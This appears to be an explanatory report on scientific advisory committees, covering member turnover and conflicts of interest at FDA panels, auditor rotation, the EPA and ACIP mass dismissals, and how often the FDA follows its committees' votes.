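The FDA's temporary members usually serve for a single meeting, an extreme case of turnover. In the Searle Civil Justice Institute's 2013 data, they made up 43% of the voters, permanent members 50% and committee chairs 7%. Among voters without conflicts of interest, temporary and permanent members supported approval at almost the same rate.

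The institute also compared members voting on the same drug, leaving out unanimous votes. Temporary members had 1.07 times the odds of voting for approval, which would raise a 60% chance to about 62%. The difference was not statistically significant, and the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 66% for the 62% figure. The two groups are therefore unlikely to differ greatly in leniency.

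Two groups can approve the same share of drugs but choose different ones, so similar approval rates do not mean similar accuracy. The comparison also does not separate experience from expertise, since temporary members' special knowledge might make up for their inexperience. The gap in experience may also be smaller than the names suggest, because the 1,483 voters in the data cast 5,719 votes in 16 years, or about four each.

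A smaller study, *Characteristics and conflicts of interest* (Khan, Elsolh and colleagues, 2021), examined 476 votes on 34 proposed uses of stomach and bowel drugs from 1998 to 2018. Chairs and standing members had 1.5 times the odds of voting for approval compared with temporary members, but this is only a hint of a difference. The confidence interval ran from 0.98 to 2.30, so the result was not significant even by the usual standard, and the study used a much stricter one because it tested several possible predictors.

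In *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared how the majority of temporary members and the majority of permanent members voted with what the FDA later did. They counted 658 temporary and 657 permanent voters across 88 drug decisions. The temporary members' majority matched the FDA's action in 87.5% of cases and the permanent members' in 80.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

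Temporary and permanent members may have disagreed with the FDA in different ways. Where the temporary members' majority differed from the agency, it was more favorable to the drug in 9 of 11 cases, compared with 10 of 17 for permanent members. Chaudhry and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.03 for the difference in patterns, but an ordinary exact test on these counts gives about 0.25, so this is weak evidence that newcomers are too lenient. Agreement with the FDA is also a doubtful measure of accuracy, because agency staff pick the temporary members and may prefer people who think as they do.

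The share of voters who were temporary members seems to have grown modestly, from 43% in the Searle data to 50% in 2017–2021, although the two studies counted slightly different committees and roles. The Tan Sheet's *FDA Using More Temporary Advisory Committee Members To Fill Vacancies* said the trend might create unpredictability for drug companies. Pink Sheet's *Expect More Temporary Members Voting In US FDA Advisory Committees* later reported that the FDA's drug center wanted expertise to match the issue at each meeting, which could mean still more temporary members.

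Unpredictable membership helps an independent panel because a company can't spend years cultivating reviewers it can't identify in advance. But it also gives the agency more control, since officials who choose half the voters for each meeting have more influence over the result than officials who must work with the members they appointed three years ago. A temporary member who wants another invitation faces the reappointment problem after every vote. The Federation of American Scientists proposed a register of temporary members and a role for committee chairs in recruiting them, which would take some of the choice away from staff.

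The best evidence that experience helps still comes from Newham and Midjord, who found that regular members herd less, and Chan and Markou, who found a link between shared meetings and broader discussion. Neither result shows that longer service caused the improvement, since the FDA may give its regular seats to better experts.

### Compulsory rotation of company auditors

No published study appears to test whether term limits make scientific panels more accurate. The best-studied comparison is compulsory rotation of company auditors. Companies pay their own auditors, so regulators worry that the two will grow too close. Some rules require a new lead audit partner after a set number of years, and others require a new audit firm.

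Research on auditors has far more data than research on panels. *Do Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure Influence Accruals Quality* (Biswas, Carey and Fu, 2025) used 25,756 annual observations of Australian companies from 2004 to 2023, whereas Khan and colleagues had 34 committee recommendations. Researchers still can't directly observe whether an audit was good, so they often look at accruals, the part of reported profit that reflects timing and estimates instead of cash. Managers can use accruals to make profits look better, so unusual ones may be a sign that the auditor was too lenient.

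*Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality* examined a system that required rotation of both audit partners and audit firms. Changing the partner appeared to improve the quality of reported earnings and investors' perceptions of them. The study found no added benefit from changing the firm after accounting for partner changes, but it could not rule out that partner rotation worked only because firm rotation was also required.

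Making auditor rotation compulsory may not itself improve audits. Chihi and Casta (2014), in *Auditor rotation and audit quality*, combined the results of earlier studies and found that leaving rotation voluntary was associated with better audits. Companies that are free to choose may change auditors when they have a good reason to, and avoid doing so in the middle of a complicated year. However, places that leave the choice to companies may have better audits for other reasons.

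Replacing an AI panel's rapporteur is like changing the audit partner, and replacing all its members is like changing the audit firm. A new partner inherits the firm's files and staff, and a new rapporteur could similarly ask the previous one what a developer had said about its last model. If the results from auditing also apply to AI panels, the EU panel would gain more from rotating its three-person teams than from replacing all 60 members in 2028.

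The comparison with auditing is loose, though. A panel member receives no fee from the developer, so rotation has less dependence to break. Rotation is also easier in auditing, because audits follow broadly the same procedure every year and a large firm has many qualified partners. A panel might have only two people who can judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and rotating that task would soon mean giving it to someone less able. Accruals are also far removed from the accuracy of a scientific judgment, so the size of any benefit in auditing is a poor guide to the size to expect on a panel.

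Disclosure may be a less disruptive alternative to rotation. The US audit regulator made it compulsory to disclose how long an auditor had worked for a company, which had previously been voluntary. *Audit regulation and auditors' behaviour* (2025) found some evidence that financial reporting then became more conservative and audits improved. The change was not clearly larger for long-serving auditors, so expecting public scrutiny may have made all auditors more careful, but another change at the time could also explain the result. The EU panel could publish how many times each rapporteur and contributor had reviewed the same developer. Outsiders could then spot a relationship that had lasted too long, and the panel would not lose anyone's expertise.

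## Mass dismissals at the EPA and the US vaccine committee

A mass dismissal removes all or most members before their terms end, whereas a term limit removes each member on a date set years in advance, whatever advice that member has given. The official who orders a mass dismissal usually chooses the replacements. Officials can also remove advisers by declining to renew them, changing the eligibility rules mid-term, or abolishing a panel. Since 2017, American officials have used mass dismissals and each of these other methods, often saying they wanted more independent or better balanced advice.

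| Date | Change | Method |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | The EPA tells nine of the 18 members of its Board of Scientific Counselors, which advises on its research, that it will not renew them | Non-renewal |
| October 2017 | The EPA bars holders of its own grants from its advisory committees | New eligibility rule that also covers sitting members |
| October 2018 | The EPA disbands the panel reviewing the evidence on soot | Abolition |
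| March 2021 | The EPA dismisses the members of the Science Advisory Board (SAB) and the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) | Mass dismissal |
| January 2025 | The EPA dismisses the members of both bodies again | Mass dismissal |
| June 2025 | The US health secretary removes all 17 members of the federal vaccine committee | Mass dismissal |

### The ban on EPA grant holders

Scott Pruitt, the EPA Administrator in President Trump's first term, issued a one-page directive on 31 October 2017. It barred anyone who currently held an EPA grant, or would benefit substantially and directly from one, from all the agency's advisory committees. It exempted state, tribal and local governments that receive EPA grants. According to EHS Daily Advisor (2017), the directive also called for regular rotation of members, to bring in fresh perspectives and avoid prolonged service.

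The EPA had previously treated its own grants as a reason for recusal from some matters, but not for exclusion. *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* (Tatel, 2020), an appeals court opinion on the directive, quotes the agency's peer review handbook as saying there should generally be "no question" that a scientist who had won a competitive EPA grant could give independent advice on other projects. Members stayed out of discussions that affected their own grants, and the public minutes recorded these recusals, according to *Natural Resources Defense Council v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (Cote, 2020), a trial court opinion.

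The new rule made sitting members choose between their grant and their seat. Peter Adams, a chemical engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, was on the panel reviewing the evidence on soot when the EPA contacted him in March 2018. He kept his grant, and the agency ended his service.

### Whether an agency grant is like a company payment

Pruitt's supporters pointed to the amount of money involved. The Daily Signal's *EPA Chief Scott Pruitt Bars Government-Funded Science Advisers From Panels* reports the EPA's calculation that members of three major panels had received about $77 million in direct grants over three years while serving. Those panels had 71 members in January 2017, so the total was roughly $1 million per seat. In the 2007 study by Eastern Research Group, FDA advisers with waivers had a median financial interest of only $14,500. However, a research grant mostly pays for staff,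 equipment and overheads, whereas a consulting fee goes to the consultant.

According to the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the directive was also an attempt to remove what Pruitt and others saw as a bias in favor of regulation. Their worry is reasonable, because a scientist whose laboratory studies the harm soot does has a career stake in soot being harmful. Li's research on grant reviewers found that scientists do favor work close to their own.

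But this bias would not depend on who funds the research. A scientist who studies soot with a grant from the National Institutes of Health has the same stake as one with an EPA grant, but the directive excluded only the EPA grant holder. If grant holders instead want to please the EPA, their bias should change with the agency's leadership. In 2018, when the administration was loosening environmental rules, a grant holder who wanted to please Pruitt would have argued against stricter limits. A steelmaker's interest in avoiding the cost of stricter limits is much more stable.

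A company can punish an adviser more easily than the EPA can. It can drop a consultant after one unwelcome opinion. The EPA awards research grants through a competition with internal and external peer review, so its leaders cannot easily retaliate against a particular scientist. They can still decide which subjects to fund, and if they could cancel individual grants at will, a grant holder would be about as vulnerable as a consultant.

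The directive's exemption for state officials is hard to reconcile with its purpose, because an official whose department depends on EPA grants also has a reason to please the agency. The exemption had a practical justification, since the law requires CASAC to include a state air pollution official. But it implies that some people with EPA funding can give useful advice, which was the reasoning behind the old policy of recusal.

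Pruitt's directive also left the rules for company employees unchanged while tightening them for university scientists with EPA grants. Federal ethics rules let a drug company's chemist help write general standards for vaccine trials, because the standards would affect the employer only as one of many companies. Under the old policy, scientists with EPA grants could similarly advise on general questions but not on their own projects.

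An EPA grant is therefore a secondary interest, but usually a weaker one than a payment from a regulated company, and recusal deals with its most obvious risk. Cote noted that the EPA had not cited any example of a grant holder giving biased advice. The lack of examples is weak evidence that no such bias existed, because there are no individual votes from EPA panels to compare. But the agency was responsible for justifying a complete ban, and it had offered half a page of explanation.

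A ban like this can change a panel's advice even if the grants never biased anyone. Suppose two-thirds of qualified scientists hold EPA grants, and 70% of them favor a stricter limit on soot, compared with 40% of the others. A committee of seven chosen at random would have a 71% chance of having a majority in favor. If the agency bars grant holders, the chance falls to 29%. An official who wanted looser limits could shift the committee this way without asking about anyone's opinions, and could truthfully say that the rule concerned only money.

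### What happened to the membership

GAO's *EPA Advisory Committees* (2019) compared the membership of EPA committees just before the change of president in January 2017 with their membership about 15 months later. It made the same comparison for 2009, when the presidency also changed parties.

| | January 2017 to March 2018 | January 2009 to March 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| SAB: share of members from universities | Fell from 77% to 50% | 83%, then 82% |
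| SAB: members who left | 45% | 35% |
| Board of Scientific Counselors: share from universities | Fell from 65% to 20% | 55%, then 56% |
| Board of Scientific Counselors: members who left | 71% | 18% |

The SAB's turnover was only ten percentage points higher than in 2009, and GAO did not class the difference as notable. The big change was in who filled the empty seats. The board lost 14 of its 36 university members, which the number of departures alone would not show.

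The Board of Scientific Counselors had 12 departures, far more than in 2009. The EPA called this inevitable because one member had resigned and five had already served six years and could not continue, which explains six of the departures. Two other committees, on clean air policy and pesticides, lost more than 60% of their members, compared with 3% and none in 2009. GAO found no notable change at 14 of the 18 committees it examined.

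The EPA said it had deliberately reduced the number of academics on the SAB because it considered 77% too large a share for one stakeholder group, and the law requires committees to be balanced. This argument has some merit, because people with similar training and funding may make the same mistakes. But academics do not necessarily share a point of view, and a toxicologist and an economist at the same university may disagree about almost everything. The law also requires balance in "the functions to be performed", and the SAB's main function is to assess science. At a congressional hearing in July 2019, Democrats and Republicans were still arguing over whether the changes were an attempt to sideline scientific analysis (Behrens, 2019, *EPA Advisory Panel Changes Split Science Committee*).

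GAO also found that the EPA did not follow its own procedure when it appointed 20 members to the SAB and CASAC in fiscal year 2018. Staff were supposed to write down which candidates they considered best qualified and why. Instead, they briefed the agency's leaders, who chose from the full list of nominees. The EPA said the briefings were more rigorous than the usual documents, but gave GAO no record of them. GAO did not assess whether the appointees were worse, but without the staff's written recommendations, outsiders cannot tell whether the leaders passed over stronger candidates.

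The agency was also careless with the conflict-of-interest checks it already had. GAO reviewed 74 members' financial disclosure forms and found that 17 lacked an ethics official's dated signature confirming that the member complied with the rules. The problem predated Pruitt, as the federal ethics office had found similar failings in forms from 2015. Signing the forms would have been an easier way to protect members' independence than banning grant holders.

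### The court rulings of 2020

Opponents brought three lawsuits against the directive, and trial judges at first dismissed all of them. In February 2019, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted the main legal argument for the directive, that the law leaves the choice of advisers to the agency (*Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler*, 2019). The judge added that the directive would be lawful even if courts could review it.

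The EPA then lost in three courts within about ten weeks. On 10 February 2020, Cote ruled against it in a case that environmental campaigners had refiled after their first attempt failed. In March, the federal appeals court in Boston revived the second lawsuit. On 21 April, the appeals court in Washington reversed the 2019 ruling in the opinion Tatel wrote.

Tatel objected mainly that the directive reversed the EPA's policy without mentioning it. The agency and the federal ethics office had both concluded that grant holders could serve. The EPA had also failed to consider whether the ban would exclude the best-qualified people. On this point, Harvard's environmental law clinic argued in its briefs that competition for EPA grants is so intense that the winners are likely to be leaders in their fields (Emmett Clinic, *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive*, 2020).

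Neither Tatel nor Cote decided whether grants bias scientists. Tatel wrote that the EPA could still adopt a policy excluding people it had previously allowed to serve, as long as it explained why. He also concluded that making such a ban mandatory required going through the federal ethics office's procedure for extra ethics rules. The rulings therefore protect panels against unexplained exclusions, but a future administration could try again by giving its reasons and following any required procedure.

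On 15 April 2020 Cote canceled the ban, according to National Law Review's *Three Strikes and the EPA’s Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out*. In June, EPA (2020) announced that it would not appeal and would return to its earlier policy. The agency noted that the decision did not affect its committees' current membership, because the court and the campaigners had agreed that the agency did not have to reopen any appointments. The ban had lasted almost two and a half years, long enough to shape the membership of the committee that advised on soot.

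### Two panels on soot

The soot review was close to an experiment on whether changing a panel's members changes its advice. Soot here means fine particulate matter, which is particles up to 2.5 micrometers across that come from sources such as burning fuel and can reach deep into the lungs. In 2018 the EPA's limits for outdoor air were 12 micrograms per cubic meter averaged over a year and 35 averaged over 24 hours.

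CASAC's seven members cannot cover every relevant science, so the EPA traditionally appointed a larger panel of specialists to help with each pollutant. The agency disbanded the soot panel on 10 October 2018. Andrew Wheeler, who had taken over from Pruitt, also appointed five new members to CASAC, so its entire membership had changed within the year, as FOX61 (2018) reported. In April 2019 the new CASAC told Wheeler that it needed more expertise and asked him to bring back the old panel or appoint a similar one, but he gave it a pool of consultants instead.

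Exactly a year after the EPA disbanded the panel, 20 of its 26 original members held a meeting hosted by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group. According to UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health, where one of the members worked, the members were unpaid and followed the usual official procedures, including open meetings. In *Indy Science Panel Touts Tougher Soot Standards, Hopes Courts Will Help* (Reilly, 2019), their chair, Chris Frey, described the limits they were provisionally considering. They sent the EPA a consensus letter on 22 October, the same week that CASAC met to discuss its own advice.

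| Source of the advice or decision | Annual limit (micrograms per cubic meter) | 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in force in 2019 | 12 | 35 |
| Dismissed panel, October 2019 | 8 to 10 | 25 to 30 |
| CASAC, December 2019 | Most members: keep 12 | Keep 35 |
| EPA decision, December 2020 | 12 | 35 |
| New CASAC, March 2022 | Majority: 8 to 10; minority: 10 to 11 | Majority: 25 to 30; minority: keep 35 |
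| EPA decision, February 2024 | 9 | 35 |

In November 2025, under President Trump's second administration, the EPA asked a federal appeals court to strike down the annual limit of 9 that the agency had set in 2024.

In autumn 2019, the dismissed panel and CASAC considered the same question using the same scientific literature. The dismissed panel wanted to cut the annual limit by between a sixth and a third, while most of CASAC wanted to leave it unchanged. This is good evidence that the choice of members can change a panel's advice on an important question.

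The reason the two panels disagreed is much harder to determine. Critics of the ban can argue that a committee of seven, which had admitted it lacked expertise, missed things that 20 specialists noticed. Defenders of the ban can reply that the dismissed panel were mostly academics inclined to find soot dangerous. Under either explanation, the dismissed panel would be expected to recommend stricter limits, so its recommendation does not show which explanation is right.

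The timing of the ban counts against EPA grants as an explanation for the difference. The ban had been in force for almost a year when the EPA disbanded the panel, and the agency had already used it to remove Adams, so the remaining members should have had few or no current EPA grants. They might still have had older grants or money from other government bodies, which the directive would have allowed.

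The comparison has other weaknesses as a test. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which hosted the panel, had sued the EPA over the grant ban, and the panel's members had reason to resent the agency for dismissing them. CASAC's members owed their seats to an administration that favored looser rules. The two groups also differed in size, in expertise and in who had chosen them. A single comparison cannot separate these influences.

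Other readings of the evidence were closer to the dismissed panel's. In September 2019, a draft by EPA staff concluded that the evidence could reasonably call the existing limits into question. The American Thoracic Society, which represents lung doctors, urged CASAC to support limits of 8 and 25 in its *ATS Comments on EPA Review of Particulate Matter Standard* (2019), and complained that the committee lacked the necessary breadth of expertise. The staff draft is probably more useful, because the staff worked for the same administration that had appointed CASAC and had less reason than a medical society to campaign for stricter limits.

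In the 2022 advice, the majority recommended the same ranges as the dismissed panel, but this was not an independent replication of the panel's work. An administration that favored stricter rules had chosen the new CASAC, and its chair, Lianne Sheppard, had been a member of the dismissed panel.

There is also no agreed right answer to score the panels against. The law requires limits that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, and the size of that margin is partly a question of values. The comparison shows that dismissing the panel probably changed the advice, but not whether it made the advice less accurate, which depends on a scientific dispute.

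### The dismissals of 2021 and 2025

After the presidency changed parties again, Administrator Michael Regan dismissed the members of the SAB and CASAC on 31 March 2021. He said he wanted to restore scientific integrity, and cited GAO's finding that the agency had not followed its own appointment process. He let the dismissed members reapply, and two of the seven people he later appointed to CASAC had served on the previous committee.

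Regan's reason for removing every member was better documented than Pruitt's reason for the grant ban. The ban had been unlawful, and GAO had found gaps in the records of 20 appointments. But these problems did not affect every member, and Regan could have reopened the disputed appointments and let the other members finish their terms. Removing everyone made it easier for a later administration to do the same.

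The next administration dismissed the EPA's advisory panel members in January 2025, within days of taking office. The EPA had earlier barred academics who held its grants from serving, but the replacements it named in 2026 include employees of steel and chemical companies that it regulates. A consistent concern about financial independence would not lead to both policies.

Defenders of all these changes can argue that elected governments are entitled to choose their own advisers. Voters cannot remove scientific advisers directly, as they can a president, and an administration may reasonably object to spending most of its term with a panel its opponents selected. Federal rules largely support this view, since committee members serve at the pleasure of the official who appointed them unless a statute or other founding authority sets different terms.

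This is a good argument for letting officials choose political advisers, but a weaker one for scientific panels. An Administrator who disagrees with CASAC can already reject its advice, although the law requires an explanation. A compliant panel would also let the Administrator present a political decision as the experts' conclusion. An Administrator who thinks stricter soot limits cost too much can defend that view to voters without having scientists say the existing limits are safe.

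If each new party in the White House dismisses the panel, a member appointed for three years may serve only until the next change of party. Staggered terms don't prevent this, because they slow only an official who waits for seats to become vacant. Scientists deciding whether to spend hundreds of hours on a review also have to consider that they may lose their seats before it is finished.

### The vaccine committee

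The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. On 9 June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime anti-vaccine activist, removed all 17 of its members. He said that the committee had persistent conflicts of interest and that removing every member was necessary to restore public confidence.

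In August 2025, Kanter and her colleagues reported that declared conflicts of interest at ACIP had fallen to historic lows. About 43% of members reported one in 2000, compared with 5% in 2024, which is about one person on a committee of 17.

The figures cover only declared conflicts and could miss indirect ties, as the FDA's disclosure system often does. Kennedy could have had the members' interests examined more closely and removed anyone with a serious undisclosed tie. Dismissing all 17 was a poor remedy for the problem he described, because it treated members with no known conflict the same as those who had one.

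His department also gave a reason unrelated to money. It said that the previous administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024, and that without the removals the new administration could not have chosen a majority until 2028. Staggered terms are meant to cause that delay, but the department had a point about the 13 appointments, because a committee that fills three-quarters of its seats in one year loses most of the benefit of staggering. An outgoing administration can also use the timing of appointments to control a panel.

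The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that on 16 March 2026, District Judge Brian Murphy blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving. Murphy concluded that Kennedy had broken the law requiring balanced committees and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people for a body meant to consist of vaccine experts. He also set aside the new committee's votes, including those weakening recommendations on hepatitis B vaccines for newborns and on COVID-19 shots, and blocked the CDC's January 2026 decision to reduce the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children.

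The administration appealed only the block on the 13 appointees. At the hearing on 6 October 2026, its lawyer argued that the order had stopped ACIP from working, because a court might block any new members too. Some of the three appeals judges also had doubts about the order. Chief Judge David Barron said it did not explain why blocking the appointees was legally justified, and found it hard to tell "what harm this relief was designed to address".

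Cote noted that federal appeals courts disagreed about whether judges can enforce the balance requirement at all, and GAO found that courts willing to hear such cases had given agencies wide discretion. A separate challenge by a group of states may avoid part of this problem because it concerns the vaccine recommendations themselves. Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul* reported that a federal judge in California allowed that challenge to proceed in September 2026.

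The ACIP order disrupted its panel more than the EPA rulings had disrupted theirs. In 2020 the judges struck down the grant ban but left the committees in place, so the people appointed under the ban kept their seats. In 2026 Murphy removed most of the appointees, which left ACIP with too few members to issue recommendations. By the October hearing ACIP had canceled two meetings and was likely to cancel a third. Neither the rulings nor the order put the dismissed experts back on their panels.

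## When agencies follow their panels and when they do not

In December 2020 the EPA followed its air pollution committee's advice and kept the annual limit on soot at 12 micrograms per cubic meter. But officials had already replaced every member of that committee, so the advice may not have changed the decision. Deference is how much a panel's advice changes an agency's decision. Researchers can count how often an agency and its panel agree, but they can't observe what the agency would have decided without the panel. If it would have made the same decision anyway, the members' conflicts of interest and length of service did not affect the result.

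### Why agreement does not prove influence

An agency can often agree with its panel without being influenced by it, because both read much the same evidence. Suppose each judges a drug correctly 94% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and neither knows what the other thinks. Both would be right 88.4% of the time (0.94²) and both wrong 0.4% of the time (0.06²), so they would agree about 89% of the time. The FDA agrees with its drug committees at almost exactly that rate.

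Agency staff also write the questions, and the wording can affect the vote. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) describes three FDA meetings at which members voted on whether to delay approval until more trial results arrived. A member who thinks a drug probably works might vote to wait, but might vote yes if asked instead whether its benefits outweigh its risks.

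The agency decides which cases to refer and chooses the people who will judge them. Daval and colleagues suggest that the FDA and its advisers may agree because the advisers persuade it, because they correctly predict what it was going to do, or because it has organized the committees to favor the decision it wants. Their data cannot separate these explanations.

Counts of how often an agency agrees with its panel can also miss some of the panel's influence. After a committee criticizes a drug, the FDA might approve it for fewer patients than the company wanted. Daval and colleagues could not systematically compare the uses that the FDA approved with those that committees recommended, so their figures would not show such a restriction.

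Close votes could provide better evidence. A drug that a committee supports by seven votes to six is probably about as good as one it opposes by seven to six. If the FDA approved far more of the narrowly supported drugs than of the narrowly opposed ones, the majority's recommendation probably influenced its decisions. A study would need many close votes to detect this.

### How often the FDA agrees with its committees

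*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 at which committees voted on medical products. The FDA's action differed from the committee's recommendation in 22% of cases, and in 75% of those the agency was more restrictive.

The FDA was much less likely to follow its committees on safety. RAPS reported that it did not follow 13 of 27 votes on safety actions, such as adding a warning or withdrawing a product. In 12 of the 13 cases, the agency did not take the recommended step within a year. The FDA therefore seemed reluctant to act, whether by approving a product or restricting one. Zhang suggested to BioWorld, a trade publication, that the agency might be protecting its credibility. The agency can also ask a company for another study and wait for the results,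 which a committee cannot do.

Daval and colleagues studied 409 FDA drug committee meetings from 2010 to 2021. Of the 298 votes they could compare with the FDA's actions, 262 (88%) matched. For new drugs, they measured agreement one year after the vote and at the end of November 2022.

| Committee's vote on a new drug | Approved within a year | Approved by 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| In favor | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
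| Against | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The later totals are smaller because they leave out eight votes that a second committee vote replaced. By November 2022, the FDA had declined to approve 67% of the drugs that committees had voted against. If its decisions had been unrelated to the votes, the FDA and the committees would still have agreed on about 62% of new drugs, because both favored most of them. They actually agreed on 88%, so the votes and decisions are clearly connected, but much of the connection could be because the FDA and the committees considered the same evidence.

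Among approved drugs, the median wait for approval was 74 days after a favorable vote and 700 days after an unfavorable one. Many of the late approvals may have relied on new trial results, so they do not necessarily mean the FDA overruled its advisers. However, the agency rarely asked a committee to review the new evidence. Committees voted a second time on only eight drugs, six of which they had opposed the first time. They supported all eight the second time, and the FDA approved them all.

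These two studies seem to disagree about whether the FDA is stricter or more lenient than its advisers, in large part because they followed products for different lengths of time. Zhang and colleagues stopped after a year. According to RAPS, they counted 48 new products that the FDA had not approved despite a favorable vote, and 29 of those later won approval. If those 29 counted as agreement, the overall rate of disagreement would fall from 22% to 14%. Daval and colleagues found that, after one year, the FDA had followed favorable and unfavorable votes about equally often. It looked more lenient than its committees only over the longer period, as it approved more drugs that had received favorable votes and more that had received unfavorable ones.

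### The fall in referrals

An agency can also avoid disagreement by not asking for advice. According to Daval and colleagues, committees reviewed over half of the new drugs the FDA approved in 2010, but only 6% in 2021. *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022) gives 59% for 2011. The number of drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021.

The FDA agreed with its committees at a fairly steady rate even as it referred fewer drugs to them. Disagreement would probably have increased if the agency had referred only its hardest cases, and fallen if it had referred only drugs for which it expected support. The agency may have done some of both, or may have wanted to avoid the work of preparing for meetings.

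The FDA came close to giving up committee reviews of individual drugs in 2025. George Tidmarsh, then head of its drug center, said in September that the agency "would like to get away" from them, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. He considered them redundant and a lot of work. *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*, an article from the health news site STAT, reports that several companies had publicly asked for meetings, and that at least three said the FDA had told them to prepare for one and then changed its mind.

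The investment bank Jefferies counted seven FDA advisory committee meetings in 2025, and the agency went against the committee's advice after three of them. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* compares this 43% rate with 16% from 2020 to 2024. The agency approved UroGen's Zusduri and GSK's Blenrep after negative votes, and rejected Seikagaku's SI-6603 after a positive one. This is weak evidence of a change in attitude, because even if the underlying rate were still 16%, there would be about a 9% chance of three or more disagreements in seven meetings.

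No FDA advisory committee considered a drug application between July 2025 and 30 April 2026, when the agency's cancer advisers met to review two from AstraZeneca. In BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*, a consultant suggested that stricter limits on people with industry ties may have reduced the FDA's access to specialists when it was already short of staff. She also blamed frequent leadership changes. If she is right about the limits, they may have led the FDA to consult its committees less often, even though they were meant to improve the committees' advice.

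Meetings became more frequent after that. In June 2026 a committee unanimously supported a Moderna flu vaccine that the FDA had declined to review earlier in the year (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). The agency had already reversed course and accepted the application, so approval after the vote would not show that the committee had persuaded it. In July another committee voted on treatments for melanoma and Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease (RAPS, *This Week at FDA*). In September FDA advisers backed Grail's blood test for many cancers but said it should not replace recommended screening (Kelly, 2026, *Grail multicancer detection test wins FDA advisers’ backing*).

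The FDA has also begun to hold what it calls expert panels, including two in summer 2025, on antidepressants in pregnancy and on hormone therapy for menopause. Critics told BioSpace that these two were one-sided. Craven (2026) reports in *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* that Daval and his colleague Aaron Kesselheim have argued that such panels may violate the federal law on advisory committees. An agency that fills a panel with people who already agree with it will follow the panel's advice almost every time.

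### The approval of aducanumab

The best-known disagreement between the FDA and one of its advisory committees concerns aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. With more data, it found that patients on a high dose had declined more slowly in one trial but not in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee on nervous system drugs whether the favorable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

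The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021, but on different grounds. It used accelerated approval, which allows it to approve a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a measure reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Aducanumab reduced amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the FDA decided this was enough. It had not asked the committee to vote on whether reducing amyloid would probably slow patients' decline.

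Technically, the FDA did not overrule the committee, because the committee had answered a different question from the one the agency used to justify approval. But the agency could have gone back to the members with the new question. Three of them resigned in protest after the approval, so they might have opposed it on that question too.

An agency may reject its panel's answer even when it has asked the right question. In 2016 the same committee voted eight to five against accelerated approval of eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, although one member said he had meant to vote in favor. The FDA approved it anyway, after what BioWorld describes as public outcry and internal debate.

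The committee that reviewed aducanumab may have had more influence outside the FDA than inside it. Its nearly unanimous vote gave doctors and insurers a public reason to doubt the drug. Medicare, the US health program for older people, later restricted coverage largely to patients in clinical trials, and in 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug. The committee's objections were not the only reason for either decision, but the drug's critics would have had much less to cite if the panel had advised in private.

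The FDA rarely approves a product after its advisory committee votes against it. The firm 3D Communications found only six such approvals from 2017 to 2022, according to Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions*.

Kesselheim, one of the three members who resigned, later worked with Daval on both the study of agreement rates and the criticism of the new expert panels. He knows the system well but also has personal reasons to want the FDA to listen to its committees. The vote counts are public, so other researchers can check them.

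### Why agencies consult panels

The simplest theory is that agencies consult panels for their expertise. The political scientists Stéphane Lavertu and David Weimer used this theory to examine the FDA's committees. If it is right, agencies should refer the cases they find hardest and sometimes change their minds afterwards. The FDA has many specialists of its own, so its committees may add less expertise than a panel advising a smaller regulator would.

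Agencies may also use panels for political cover. Susan Moffitt has linked the FDA's use of committees to its efforts to promote its reputation. Sheila Jasanoff argued in *The Fifth Branch* (1990) that advisers not only supply facts but also help negotiate where science ends and policy begins, and that their support can make an agency's decision more legitimate. According to the STAT article, some FDA staff thought the agency had sometimes held meetings for political cover instead of scientific discussion.

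An agency that used its panel to shield itself from criticism would avoid consulting it when it expected the panel to disagree. In 2021, the FDA's vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine for the general population. A few months later, the FDA authorized the dose without reconvening the committee. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review, interprets the findings of Daval and colleagues to mean that the FDA uses committees to gain public legitimacy but avoids reconvening them before controversial reversals. The pattern could also have a more innocent explanation, because reconvening a committee takes time and the agency may have considered the new evidence clear.

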